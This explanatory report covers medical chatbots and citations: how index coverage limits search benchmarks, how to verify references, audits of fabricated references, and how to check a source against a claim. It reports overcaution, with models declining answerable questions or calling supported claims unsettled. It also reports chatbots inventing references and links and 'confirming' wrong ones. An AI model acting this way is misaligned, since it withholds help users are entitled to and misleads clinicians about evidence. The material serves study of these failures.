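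A developer can reduce false answers by limiting a chatbot to a trusted collection and telling it to decline when the collection has no answer. Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, measured the drawbacks of this approach. In 2024 they put 62 cancer questions in Japanese to GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Only half the questions had answers on the website of Japan's national cancer information service.

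| Model and source | Answered, of 31 covered by the website | Answered, of 31 not covered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, cancer website | 22 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5, cancer website | 30 | 0 |
| GPT-4, Google results | 14 | 16 |
| GPT-3.5, Google results | 28 | 22 |
| Either model, no search | 31 | 31 |

With the cancer website as its only source, GPT-4 gave no false or harmful answers and GPT-3.5 gave two. Without any search, about 40% of the answers were false or harmful. But the chatbots limited to the website answered only 36% and 48% of the questions, and GPT-4 declined nine questions that the website does answer.

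Searching the open web with Google let the chatbots answer some of the questions that the cancer website didn't cover, but 6 of GPT-4's 16 answers (38%) and 11 of GPT-3.5's 22 (50%) were false or harmful. These rates are about as bad as with no search. Nishisako and colleagues report them as 19% and 35% because they divide by all 31 questions, including those the chatbots declined to answer.

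## What an index of freely available abstracts can find and what it misses

Buckley and colleagues copied 3,474,245 papers from OpenAlex for CaBot, but only 1,623,047 (46.7%) had an abstract. CaBot's search cannot find the other 1.85 million, including any that a physician would cite.

### A ceiling for CaBot's score

If the target references had abstracts at the same rate as the whole collection, search alone could find at most 46.7% of them. CaBot's underlying model, o3, can also name papers from memory, and without search it found 27% of the targets. If it does equally well on papers that have no abstract, the highest possible score is

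0.467 + 0.533 × 0.27 = 0.61, or 61%.

CaBot scored 54% (95% confidence interval 50% to 58%). By this calculation, that is within seven points of the best score any search method could reach with this index.

The calculation assumes that the targets resemble the rest of the collection, which is doubtful. The collection holds everything the journals published, including letters, editorials and news, but physicians probably cite mostly research articles and reviews, which usually have abstracts. The table shows how the results change if more of the targets have abstracts. In each row, CaBot misses 46 of every 100 targets.

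| Targets with a searchable abstract | Highest possible score | Misses due to a missing abstract | Other misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.7% | 61% | 39 | 7 |
| 70% | 78% | 22 | 24 |
| 87% | 91% | 9 | 37 |

A score of 54% is compatible with both the first and last rows, but a developer who wants a better score should look for more abstracts in the first case and improve the search or the model's choice of papers in the last.

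The calculation also assumes that o3 remembers papers with and without abstracts equally well. Papers without abstracts include many old and obscure ones, which models recall badly, but also some famous ones whose publishers withhold the abstract. If o3 could recall only 10% of the papers without abstracts, the ceiling in the first row would fall to 52%. If it could recall 40% of them, the ceiling would be 68%. The ceiling at 46.7% coverage could range from 47%, if o3 recalls only papers that have abstracts, to 74%, if it recalls only papers that don't.

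Missing journals should not lower the highest possible score on the revised test, because the index includes every journal in the test. But the index still covers only 204 high-impact journals, so Buckley and colleagues may have dropped the claims that cite other journals. That could be one reason the test shrank. If so, the 54% doesn't apply to claims whose source is in a lower-impact journal.

### Letters, editorials and old papers

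Many publications never had an abstract, so a search of abstracts misses them. *Publications in PubMed on Ebola and the 2014 outbreak* found that letters made up 10.4% of the 2014 Ebola records in PubMed but none of the records with an abstract. Editorials made up 11.0% of all the records and 0.8% of those with an abstract. Missing editorials does little harm to someone looking for evidence, but missing letters matters more because the first report of a side effect or an unusual case is sometimes a letter.

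Age is the other main reason. The National Library of Medicine did not routinely include abstracts until 1975, so an older paper may have a printed summary that never reached the database. A table in the library's *MEDLINE* (2023) gives the share of records with an abstract in MEDLINE, the curated core of PubMed. The last column below applies the ceiling formula to each period, with recall from memory fixed at 27%.

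| Publication years | MEDLINE records with an abstract | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| 1970–1974 | 3% | 29% |
| 1975–1979 | 41% | 57% |
| 1985–1989 | 61% | 71% |
| 1995–1999 | 75% | 82% |
| 2005–2009 | 83% | 87% |
| 2020–2023 | 88% | 91% |

Even if a system's search and memory worked equally well for every period, it would seem to do worse on older papers because the index is missing more of them. These gaps may contribute to the drop in accuracy before 1990 in CPC-Bench, but they are a poor explanation for the drop after 2020, when MEDLINE's coverage is best. Comparing o3 alone with CaBot for each period would help separate the effect of the gaps from other causes, because gaps in the index can't affect a model that doesn't search.

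### Abstracts that publishers withhold

Publishers register their articles' DOIs with Crossref, a nonprofit, and can deposit abstracts there for anyone to use. The Initiative for Open Abstracts has urged them to do so since 2020. Kramer (2024), in *More open abstracts?*, reports that the share of recent journal articles with an abstract in Crossref rose from 21% in September 2020 to 52% in October 2024. Some of the growth came from Wiley, which started depositing abstracts in August 2023 and had covered 77% of its current articles by the end of that year, according to Crossref's *I4OA Hall of Fame 2023 edition*. Elsevier and Taylor & Francis still deposited none.

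OpenAlex fills many of these gaps with abstracts from PubMed and publishers' web pages. In November 2022 it removed the abstracts of Springer Nature's closed articles (those that aren't open access). In October 2024 it still had abstracts for 83% of journal articles from 2022 to 2024, but the next month it removed the abstracts of Elsevier's closed articles too. Kramer estimated that OpenAlex would lose about 1.1 million abstracts of recent articles, and up to 11.5 million in all, in this second removal.

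Before the removal, OpenAlex had abstracts for 82% of Elsevier's recent articles. By September 2025, it had them for 22.5% of Elsevier's articles from 2022 to 2024, according to Library Learning Space (2025), which summarizes a post by the librarian Aaron Tay. Tay attributes the drop to publishers recognizing the value of abstracts for AI and now negotiating licences for them. Kramer also notes that Elsevier has its own AI tool, which uses abstracts heavily.

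Closed articles in these publishers' journals include a good deal of important clinical research, such as papers in Elsevier's *The Lancet* and Springer Nature's *Nature Medicine*. The removals also mean that an index's contents depend on when its developer copied OpenAlex. A copy from October 2024 would still contain the abstracts of Elsevier's closed articles, but one from 2025 would not. Two teams could therefore get different scores with the same model and search software.

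### How complete the databases are now

Published coverage figures vary widely, mainly because they count different things. Borrego and Urbano (2025) found that 107.3 million of the 271.3 million records in *OpenAlex* had no abstract in November 2025. That total includes millions of library guides, tables of contents and similar items that nobody would expect to have one. Czuma (2026), in *Invisible to humans, visible to machines*, randomly sampled 4,000 research articles from the open-access part of PubMed Central, the free full-text archive linked to PubMed, and looked up each abstract in several databases.

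| Database and date | Records counted | Share with an abstract | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAlex, November 2025 | All records | 60% | Borrego and Urbano |
| OpenAlex, October 2024 | Journal articles, 2022–2024 | 83% | Kramer |
| Crossref, October 2024 | Journal articles, 2022–2024 | 52% | Kramer |
| MEDLINE, January 2023 | All records, 2020–2023 | 88% | National Library of Medicine |
| PubMed, June 2026 | Open-access research articles, 2024 | 99% | Czuma |
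| OpenAlex, June 2026 | Open-access research articles, 2024 | 99% | Czuma |
| Crossref, June 2026 | Open-access research articles, 2024 | 75% | Czuma |

PubMed and OpenAlex have abstracts for almost all recent open-access research. Crossref's coverage is less complete, and it had no abstracts for the 360 Elsevier articles in Czuma's sample, although all were free to read. The 2026 figures don't cover closed articles, which are the ones affected by the removals from OpenAlex. Kramer's figure of 83% predates the removal of Elsevier abstracts, so the current figure is probably lower.

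MEDLINE's 88% includes letters and editorials, and it would be hard to reach without the closed articles of the largest publishers. A developer of a medical search tool would therefore be better off taking abstracts from PubMed first and using OpenAlex for papers that PubMed lacks. Many tools don't have this choice built in. *Scholarly AI Search Shortcomings and the Need for Better Metadata* (Webster, 2026) lists OpenAlex, Crossref, Semantic Scholar, PubMed and arXiv as the main sources for AI search tools, and they mostly supply titles and abstracts.

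The text in the abstract field may also be incomplete or not an abstract at all. Kim, Holst and Ginis (2026), in *One in Eight OpenAlex Abstracts Has Integrity Issues*, examined 10,000 English-language journal articles that OpenAlex lists as having an abstract. In 12% of them, the text was not a valid abstract. Some records had only the last sentence or two, some had a cookie notice or a citation, and many stopped after exactly 200 characters. One record gave patients' recurrence rate without naming their disease, so a search for that disease would probably miss it.

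The 12% depends on what counts as a valid abstract, since the two human raters at first rejected 6.8% and 23.1% of the same 1,000 texts. After the raters agreed on rules, a language model applied those rules to the full sample and rejected 20.5% of abstracts from before 2000 and 6.5% of those from 2020 to 2025. Old papers are therefore at a disadvantage even when they appear to have an abstract. If 12% of CaBot's abstracts were useless for search, its real coverage would be 41% and the ceiling 57%. CaBot leaves out abstracts shorter than 100 characters, which removes some of the placeholders but not the 200-character fragments.

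### Facts that are not in the abstract

A fact that an author cites may appear in a paper's methods, a table or a supplement but not in its abstract. The 120 pg/mL threshold is easy to find because it is the main result of the 2006 gastrin study. A claim about how many patients felt flushed after the injection could cite the same study, but a search of abstracts might miss it because the abstract may not mention flushing.

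Wang, Shaulsky and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism*, measured how often this happens using dictyBase, a database about the social amoeba *Dictyostelium*. Its curators write short statements about genes and cite a paper for each. The researchers used a language model to help judge whether the cited paper's abstract supported the statement.

| What the abstract supports | Pairs of claim and paper | Share |
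|---|---|---|
| The claim in full detail | 816 | 44% |
| Only the core of the claim | 654 | 35% |
| Not enough to support it | 387 | 21% |

According to one statement, the messenger RNA of one gene peaks at 20 hours of development. The abstract of the cited paper describes the study in general terms and doesn't mention this peak. All the papers in the test had abstracts in the index, so the 21% is an additional problem that better abstract coverage would not solve.

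A search of abstracts can still find a paper whose abstract doesn't support the claim, as long as the abstract is on the right topic, but searching the full text helps. The researchers split each article into short passages, searched those, and ranked each article by its best passage. For claims that the abstract didn't support, this substantially improved both how many of the cited papers the search found and how high it ranked them. Finding papers for these claims was still harder than for claims that the abstract supported.

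The share could be quite different in clinical medicine than in amoeba genetics. Curators' notes may be unusually detailed, but many clinical claims also depend on details such as a number, a subgroup or a side effect. Webster quotes an earlier study of MEDLINE articles by Jimmy Lin, who found that searching paragraph-sized passages of full text consistently worked better than searching abstracts. Webster also cites a review by Guowei Li and colleagues, who found that abstracts often omit important features of a study and sometimes misstate its findings. When an abstract misstates the findings, a search of abstracts could return the paper for a claim that its results don't support.

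The AutoResearchBench benchmark shows how hard it can be to find a paper by its details. Its 600 questions about computer science papers use clues taken from exact values and experimental details deep in the text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, since superseded, answered 7.8% of them on a single attempt and 21% when any of 16 attempts could count. The benchmark doesn't compare abstracts with full text, so it can't show how much of the difficulty comes from the index and how much from questions that combine several obscure clues.

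### When the full text is worth reading

Once a system has found a paper, reading the full text brings a smaller and less certain benefit. *Affinage* (2026) describes a system that summarizes the literature on each human gene. Reading full papers yielded 16.2% more findings than reading abstracts, but that stage cost about 15 times as much. When a language model compared the finished summaries, it rated the full-text version better for 20 genes, the abstract version better for 24, and the two equal for 33. Abstracts may be enough for a general summary, but a specific number that needs a source may appear only in the full text.

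Weaker models can do worse with more text. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) gave models the studies behind published reviews and tested whether they reached the same conclusions. DeepSeek R1 gained 4.8% in accuracy from full text compared with abstracts. HuatuoGPT-o1-70B, a medical model, did up to 24.8% better with abstracts alone, probably because it couldn't handle such long inputs. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may cope better.

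Length is also a problem for search, according to *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), because the programs that turn text into vectors handle long documents poorly, and the body of a paper is far longer than the texts they are trained on. One solution is to split papers into passages, as the *Dictyostelium* study did. ScholarCatalyst instead searches only the abstracts and lets the model open sections of the papers it finds. This takes less computation, but it can't find a relevant paper if nothing in the abstract suggests its relevance.

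OpenScholar, a system from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, searches passages from about 45 million open-access papers. An index like this can find a detail in a table, but it has no full text for closed papers. Naser estimates that only 50% to 55% of the literature is open access.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose one index has abstracts for 85% of the papers that people cite, and another has the full text of 50%, all of which are also in the first index. Suppose also that, whether or not a paper is open access, its abstract is insufficient for 21% of claims, the rate in the *Dictyostelium* study.

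| Index | Calculation | Claims whose evidence is in the index |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts only | 0.85 × 0.79 | 67% |
| Open-access full text only | 0.50 | 50% |
| Full text where available, otherwise abstracts | 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.79 | 78% |

Under these assumptions, an index of abstracts contains the evidence for more claims than an index of open-access full text, and an index that combines them covers more than either. The gap should narrow for new papers, because research funded by the US government has had to be free to read since 2025, but older closed papers will remain hard to search.

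### What gaps in the index do to an evaluation

An evaluator who scores only the final list of references can't tell whether a paper is missing because the model searched poorly or because the index has gaps. If the index has no searchable text for a paper, failing to find it is weak evidence of how well the model searches. Gaps in the index can also make two models look more alike than they are, since both will fail on most of the same claims.

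A language model that checks references by reading only their abstracts can make the opposite mistake, rejecting a good citation because the evidence is elsewhere in the paper. Suppose a system gives 100 references, 90 of which support their claims. If the abstract is insufficient for 21% of those 90 and the checker calls them unsupported, it will wrongly reject about 19. Even if it also catches all 10 bad references, about two thirds of the references it rejects will be sound.

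The same set of references could also get a high or a low score depending on which model checks it. In *DeepSciVerify*, Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues (2026) gave several models pairs of claims and abstracts and asked whether the abstract supported the claim, contradicted it or gave too little information. GPT-5.4 answered "not enough information" for 33% of the claims that the test set counts as supported. The test set pairs each claim with an abstract as its evidence, so this looks more like excessive caution than a lack of evidence in the abstracts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to err in the other direction, answering "supported" for 34% of the claims that the abstracts could not settle.

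Sadeghi and colleagues' system reads the abstract first and looks for the full text only when the abstract doesn't settle the question. It settled 67% of claims from the abstract and scored 4.5 points higher than the best checker that read only abstracts. The final test had only 91 claims, so the gain amounts to about four claims. The system found abstracts for 94.9% of the 412 cited papers and full text for 80.8%, so some papers could be checked only against their abstracts.

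To make such results interpretable, an evaluator should report:

- the database behind the index, the date of the copy, and any limits on journals or years
- how many target references have a record in the index, how many have a usable abstract, and how many have full text
- the score for targets with searchable text and for those without, next to the same model's score without search on both groups
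- coverage for each publication period, if the scores are broken down by date
- what the checker read for each reference, with "could not tell from the abstract" counted separately from "unsupported"

Most of this takes little work, because the evaluator already has the list of targets and the index. For CaBot, someone with both could count how many of the 659 targets have a searchable abstract. That count would show which row of the first table is most accurate, and so whether CaBot needs a better search or more abstracts.

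## Checking that a reference exists and its details are right

Anyone can check a reference with free databases, whether the model recalled it or found it in a search. The first two steps are enough for simple cases, and the rest are for references that don't immediately match a database record.

1. Enter the DOI at doi.org or the PMID in PubMed and see which paper opens.
2. Compare the record with the reference: title, authors, journal, year, volume and pages.
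3. If there is no identifier, or it opens the wrong paper, search for the exact title in quotation marks. If that finds nothing, try a distinctive phrase from the title.
4. Search for the first author and the year with a word or two about the subject. Then look up the journal, volume and first page.
5. Repeat the searches in a second database, such as Crossref, OpenAlex or Google Scholar.
6. If the paper exists, look for a retraction notice on its PubMed record and on the publisher's page.
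7. Decide whether to keep the reference, correct it or drop it.

An identifier that opens a paper proves little until the reader compares that paper's title with the one in the reference, because a wrong PMID usually belongs to another paper. A DOI that doesn't open anything may be made up or mistyped, and searching for the title usually shows which.

The page lookup in step 4 can give positive evidence that a reference is fabricated. The invented paper by Halvorsen, Brandt and Oyelaran on the gastrin threshold was supposed to be in *Pancreas*, volume 38, issue 4, pages 412–418. If the journal's table of contents lists a different article on those pages, and no database has the title, the reader can be almost certain that the paper doesn't exist. The lookup doesn't work for online journals that number their articles instead of their pages.

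A retracted paper can pass every other check, because it exists and its details can all be correct. A model working from memory has no record of retractions issued after its training cutoff.

| What the checks show | What it means | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The identifier opens the right paper and every detail matches | The reference is accurate | Check whether the paper supports the claim |
| The paper exists but a detail or the identifier is wrong | Bibliographic error | Copy the details from the database record |
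| The title doesn't exist, but the same authors have a similar paper | A garbled reference, or an invention that resembles a real paper | Treat the real paper as a new suggestion and check it from the start |
| PubMed has no record, but another database links to the work | A real work outside PubMed | Keep it, with the details from that database |
| No database has it, and another article is on its pages | Almost certainly fabricated | Drop it |
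| No database has it, and there are no pages to look up | Unverified | Drop it, or ask a librarian |
| The paper has a retraction notice | A real paper that its journal has withdrawn | Don't use it as support |

### Why a work missing from PubMed may still exist

PubMed mainly covers biomedical journals. A doctor may have good reason to cite a textbook, a conference abstract, a guideline on a society's website or an engineering paper about an implant, and PubMed may have none of them.

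A first search can miss real references even in larger databases. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers and found no match for 4.9%, or about 5.4 million. They checked unmatched references by hand and found that many were to non-academic sources or had titles that their software had extracted badly. Removing the non-academic sources and correcting the titles left 1.54% unmatched, and a search of Google Scholar reduced the number further, so most of the 5.4 million were not fabricated.

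Google Scholar can also make an invented reference look real. Some of its entries come only from other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these that they couldn't link to any real publication. An entry with no link to the work itself shows only that somebody has cited it. Zhao and colleagues' own method treats a title as real if several papers have cited it, so it would miss an invented reference that several authors had copied.

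### ChatGPT-5 and the way errors cluster

Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, compared 2,736 references from ChatGPT-5 with PubMed by hand. They turned 70 recommendations from four orthopaedic guidelines into questions about hip fractures, shoulder tendon injuries, hip dysplasia in children and cancer in the thigh bone. Five medical students each put all 70 questions to the paid version in February and March 2026, producing 350 answers. ChatGPT could search the web, but the researchers neither controlled nor recorded whether it did.

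They classed 195 references (7.13%) as fabricated and 1,350 (49.34%) as fully correct. Only 28 of the 350 answers (8%) had no error in any reference.

| Detail | References with this detail wrong |
|---|---|
| PMID | 37.28% |
| Title | 30.70% |
| Pages | 27.49% |
| Volume | 25.58% |
| Journal | 18.90% |
| Authors | 16.23% |
| Year | 7.24% |

If these errors were independent of one another, multiplying the seven success rates would give the share of fully correct references:

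0.627 × 0.693 × 0.725 × 0.744 × 0.811 × 0.838 × 0.928 ≈ 0.15, or 15%.

The real share was more than three times that, because the errors were concentrated in about half of the references, which had more than three wrong details each on average. When the journal was wrong, the volume and pages were often wrong too, as you would expect if the model had mixed up two papers.

Errors also clustered by answer. If each reference independently had a 49.34% chance of being correct, an answer with eight references would be free of errors less than 1% of the time, compared with the observed 8%. Perhaps ChatGPT searched the web for the good answers, but the study did not record whether it did. A user who finds one wrong detail should therefore check the rest of that reference carefully, and then the other references in the same answer.

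Some of the 195 references (7.13%) counted as fabricated may be real works, because Bernstein and colleagues applied that label if the study did not exist, if PubMed did not index it, or if its PMID belonged to no published study. One student checked each answer, and no one repeated the check. The researchers also did not assess whether the papers were relevant, so fewer than 49% of the references may have been usable as evidence.

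### Asking a chatbot to confirm its references

Gao and colleagues had the chatbots check their own references. They collected 2,000 references between July and December 2025 from the free versions of five chatbots: Grok-2, ChatGPT (GPT-4.1), Gemini 2.5 Flash, Perplexity and DeepSeek. The paper gives DeepSeek's model as "GPT-4", which is an OpenAI model, so the version is uncertain. The paper also does not report whether the chatbots searched the web. After each list of ten references, the researchers asked the chatbot to confirm each reference's DOI, PubMed ID and Google Scholar link, and they scored the confirmed version.

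They checked these three details against the databases. They had given the chatbot the abstract of a medical article, so they also checked whether that article cited the paper. A reference that failed every applicable check was a "complete miss". Overall, 47.8% of references were complete misses, ranging from 11.2% for Grok to 78.5% for Gemini.

A complete miss can be a real, relevant paper with the right title if its identifiers and link are wrong and the original article didn't cite it. The chatbots gave a correct DOI for 31% of all references and a correct PubMed ID for 19%. Grok's good result depends heavily on its Google Scholar links, which were right for 87% of its references, while its PubMed IDs were right for only 37%. A chatbot can build a Google Scholar search link from the title alone, so links may be easier to get right than DOIs or PubMed IDs.

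Gao and colleagues conclude that asking the chatbot to confirm its references did not appear to improve their accuracy. But they report no scores from before the request and had no comparison group without it, so the request might have helped a little, done nothing or made accuracy worse. Nearly half the references still failed every check afterwards, so a chatbot's confirmation is no substitute for looking the paper up.

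### How software decides that two references match

Checking thousands of references by hand is impractical, so researchers use software that searches databases and scores how well each result matches. The rule behind the scores in Naser's audit is a simple example:

score = 60 × title similarity + 20 × author overlap + 20 × year agreement.

Title similarity is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words across both (the Jaccard index). The table shows the results of applying the rule, with the audit's main cutoff of 80, to four invented references, each compared with the most similar real paper.

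| Invented reference | Title | Authors | Year | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right title and year, completely wrong authors | 60 | 0 | 20 | 80 | Match |
| First 7 words of a 14-word title, everything else right | 30 | 20 | 20 | 70 | No match |
| A real 7-word title with one word changed, right authors and year | 45 | 20 | 20 | 85 | Match |
| Right title, wrong authors and year | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 | No match |

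The third could be an invented sequel, with "III" in its title where the real paper has "II". The two titles share six of their eight distinct words, so the software would accept it. The second refers to a real paper and has no false details, but the software would reject it because its title is shortened. Many medical papers have long subtitles that a model may leave out. With a lower cutoff, the software would accept such references, but it would also accept more invented ones.

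Naser tested the method by having GPT-4.1-mini search the web for a sample of the references. All 75 of the sampled confirmed matches were real. Of the 75 sampled references that scored below 65, 8 were also real, although the software had treated them as fabricated even under the looser cutoff. Most references that scored between 65 and 79 were real, as the audit's earlier results showed. If the sample is representative, about 17% of all the references in the audit did not exist, compared with the headline figure of 41.7%. However, the sample is small, and GPT-4.1-mini could have made mistakes when checking it.

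Naser also trained a program to spot bad references from their text alone. Unmatched references tended to list fewer authors, and 5% of them included "et al.", compared with 22% of matched ones. The program scored 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it averaged 0.83 on references from models left out of its training. Its training labels came from the cutoff of 80, so it partly learned to recognize garbled references to real papers. It could help a publisher decide which references to check first, but it can't show that any particular one is fabricated.

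### When several models name the same paper

Models tend to agree on real papers and to invent different false ones. In Naser's audit, 16.5% of the titles that only one model gave matched a real work, compared with 87.4% of those that two models gave and 95.6% of those that three or more gave. When one model was asked three times, 28.6% of the titles it gave only once were real, compared with 88.9% of those it gave at least twice.

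These figures may be too favourable. They may include answers to prompts that supplied a list of papers, and models that choose from the same list tend to agree on real papers. If so, agreement between models working from memory is weaker evidence that a paper exists than the figures suggest. Related models also agree more often than unrelated ones, as GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano did, so checking a reference with a second model from the same developer may be less useful.

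Keeping only the papers that several models return also favours well-known ones. The right source for a narrow clinical claim may be a paper that only one model returns, and this filter would remove it. Even when models agree on a title, the year or page numbers may be wrong. For one or two references, searching for the title is quicker and more reliable than querying three chatbots.

### Broken links and invented ones

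Chatbots that search the web often cite a link instead of a full reference. Rao and colleagues tested links from commercial models and from deep research agents, which search many times and write long reports. If a link didn't work, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classed the link as stale if the archive had a copy, which meant that the page had once existed, and as hallucinated if it didn't.

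Across ten models and agents from 2025 or earlier, 5% to 18% of links were dead and 3% to 13% were hallucinated. Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research agent had the highest hallucination rate, at 13.3%. The rate for OpenAI's deep research agent was 3.5%, lower than for most of the ordinary search models. Every dead link from four of the OpenAI search models was hallucinated, which suggests that those models made up some addresses instead of copying them from search results. On medical questions in a second test, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links were dead, compared with 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

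The archive is incomplete, so a real page that it never saved can count as hallucinated. Academic publishers also often block automated visitors with a "403 Forbidden" error, even when the page exists. When the researchers opened a sample of these links in a real browser, 99.7% worked. Someone who gets this error should open the link in a browser before concluding that the page is missing.

Rao and colleagues then gave three models a tool, urlhealth, that visits a link and reports whether it works. The models could use it to correct their answers before giving them.

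| Model, with web search | Dead links without the tool | Dead links with the tool | Links the tool couldn't classify |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

This is a better check than asking the model to confirm its references, because the tool brings in information from outside the model. However, the last column makes the results less impressive, since 11% of a sample of 600 unclassified links were dead. If that rate holds for each model, the tool missed dead links amounting to about 2% of all links from Claude and GPT-5.1. The model also has to act on what the tool reports, and GPT-5-nano kept suggesting links that the tool had already flagged, in one case for 14 rounds.

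A working link, like a DOI, can lead to the wrong page, so the reader needs to compare the page with the reference.

### Invented references in published papers

Topaz and colleagues' audit, a research letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026, covers about 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. According to ThePrint, an Indian news site, the researchers verified 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. If their software had wrongly flagged just one in 10,000 real references, it would have produced about 9,700 false alarms, more than twice the number of fabrications they report. They therefore added a language model and human reviewers to check the results. Topaz puts the accuracy of the whole process at 91%.

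Reports of the audit count fabrication in two ways. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) counts papers with at least one fabricated reference: one in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. 林's *AI催生生物医学科研危机* (2026), a Chinese newspaper interview with Topaz, counts the fabricated references themselves: about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 56.9 in early 2026. One in 277 is about 36 in 10,000, so the two figures for 2026 are consistent if affected papers had an average of about 1.6 fabricated references each. The widely quoted twelvefold increase seems to refer to references, since the share of affected papers rose about tenfold.

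The interview also reports 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 review articles and 10.6 per 10,000 other papers. These are probably the numbers of papers with at least one fabricated reference. The whole audit found 11.4 such papers and 16.4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. The rates for reviews and other papers would average 16.4 only if nearly all the papers were reviews, but would average 11.4 if about one in eight were.

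In the worst case that Topaz describes, 18 of the 30 references checked in a 2025 cancer journal article were fabricated. At the time of the audit, 98.4% of the affected papers had not been corrected or retracted.

Zhao and colleagues use a different method and get much higher numbers. They measure the share of unmatched references before language models became common, treat it as the normal error rate, and attribute any increase since then to hallucination, without deciding whether each unmatched reference is fabricated. For instance, if 1.0% of references had no match before 2023 and 1.3% have none now, they would estimate that 0.3% of references are hallucinated.

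| Collection | Estimated hallucinated references, August 2025 | Share of references |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed Central (biomedical papers) | 8,140 | 0.27% |
| arXiv (physics, mathematics, computing) | 3,353 | 0.39% |
| SSRN (social sciences, law) | 767 | 1.91% |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 478 | 0.21% |

Assuming that the trend continued after August, they estimate 146,932 hallucinated references in the four collections in 2025.

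Zhao and colleagues' figure for hallucinated references in PubMed Central in one month is twice what Topaz and colleagues' audit found in more than three years. Part of the reason is that the audit left out references without PubMed identifiers, according to Practical Neurology, and invented references are especially likely to lack one. The audit tested how many of the references it flagged were fabricated, but not how many fabrications it missed, so its count is best read as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues also call their estimate conservative, but it would be too high if something other than AI use had made references harder to match since 2022. They found more hallucinated references in papers whose wording suggested heavy use of AI, which supports their explanation.

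Most affected papers had only a few unmatched references among many real ones, so a reader who checks three or four from a long list can easily miss an invented one. A well-known author's name doesn't show that a reference is real, either. Real people named as authors in invented arXiv references had published 69% more papers than the authors in comparable real references.

### Whether readers notice

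Editors and reviewers let most invented references through. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of those submitted to arXiv pass its moderation. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. That figure may include some real works that the databases lack, which an editor would have no reason to remove. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found that nearly 300 papers from three leading language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 each contained at least one invented reference, even though many of the reviewers were presumably familiar with the problem.

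These results don't show whether reviewers looked at the references and were fooled, or never looked. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, November 2026) describes a trial in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* that seems to bear on this. Twenty emergency and trauma doctors at four German hospitals each read four abstracts written by GPT-5. Half of the abstracts made accurate claims, and half made false ones with plausible explanations. The doctors said they would act on 31 of 40 accurate abstracts (78%) and 23 of 40 false ones (58%). They rated the two kinds almost equally for accuracy, precision and structure.

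The trial is small, and the difference between 78% and 58% could be due to chance. It also tested whether doctors recognize false medical claims, which is a different skill from recognizing a paper that doesn't exist. *Confidence without consensus* (2026), a urology paper, summarizes studies of whether reviewers can tell AI-written abstracts from human ones. Results range from reasonable accuracy to near-total failure, but this is also a different skill, because an AI-written abstract can be true. The trial and these studies suggest that good writing is a poor guide to whether a source is sound. Neither measures how often doctors who read an invented reference look it up.

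Topaz started the audit after nearly publishing an invented reference in a commentary polished with a chatbot. Knowing that chatbots invent references, Topaz had checked every one, but the chatbot still added a paper that didn't exist, and a journal editor questioned it. An AI tool can change a text's references at any stage of editing, so the final version is the one to check.

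## Checking that the source supports the clinical claim

After confirming that a paper exists and that its details are right, the reader still has to check whether it supports the claim. The title isn't enough to show this, so the reader has to find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim.

1. Split the answer into single statements, each of which could be true or false on its own. Repeat the patient group and the treatment in each one, so that none of them depends on the sentence before it.
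2. Find the passage in the source that deals with each statement, going to the full text if the abstract doesn't settle the matter. A sentence in the introduction may only describe another group's study, and in that case check the other study.
3. Compare the passage with the statement on five points: the population (which patients), the intervention (which treatment or test, and against what), the outcome, the size of the effect, and the certainty ("may reduce" or "reduces", association or cause).
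4. Give the statement one of the four verdicts in the table.

| Verdict | When it applies | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The passage backs every point | Keep the reference |
| Partly supported | The passage backs some points but not all | Narrow the statement, or find a source for the rest |
| Unsupported | The passage backs none of it, or concerns different patients or a different treatment | Find another source or drop the statement |
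| Contradicted | The passage reports the opposite | Correct the statement |

In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, evaluating and fact-checking the models' answers took between 10 minutes and an hour per review. Someone with less time should start by checking the statements that would change a patient's treatment.

### A trial of men cited for women

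Suppose a chatbot answers, "In women with high cholesterol, pravastatin cuts the risk of a heart attack by 31% and reduces deaths from any cause." It cites "Prevention of coronary heart disease with pravastatin in men with hypercholesterolemia", a real 1995 paper, with the correct PMID. The paper reports a trial that compared pravastatin with a placebo in 6,595 men.

| Point | The answer | The trial | Match? |
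|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Women with high cholesterol | Men aged 45 to 64 with high cholesterol | No |
| Intervention | Pravastatin | Pravastatin, 40 mg a day | Yes |
| Outcome | Heart attacks | Non-fatal heart attacks and deaths from coronary disease, counted together | Roughly |
| Size | 31% lower risk | 31% lower risk | Yes |
| Certainty | "Reduces deaths from any cause" | 22% fewer deaths, just short of statistical significance | No, too strong |

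The trial included no women, so it supports neither statement in the answer. A reader who checked only the drug and the number would have missed this, because both match the trial.

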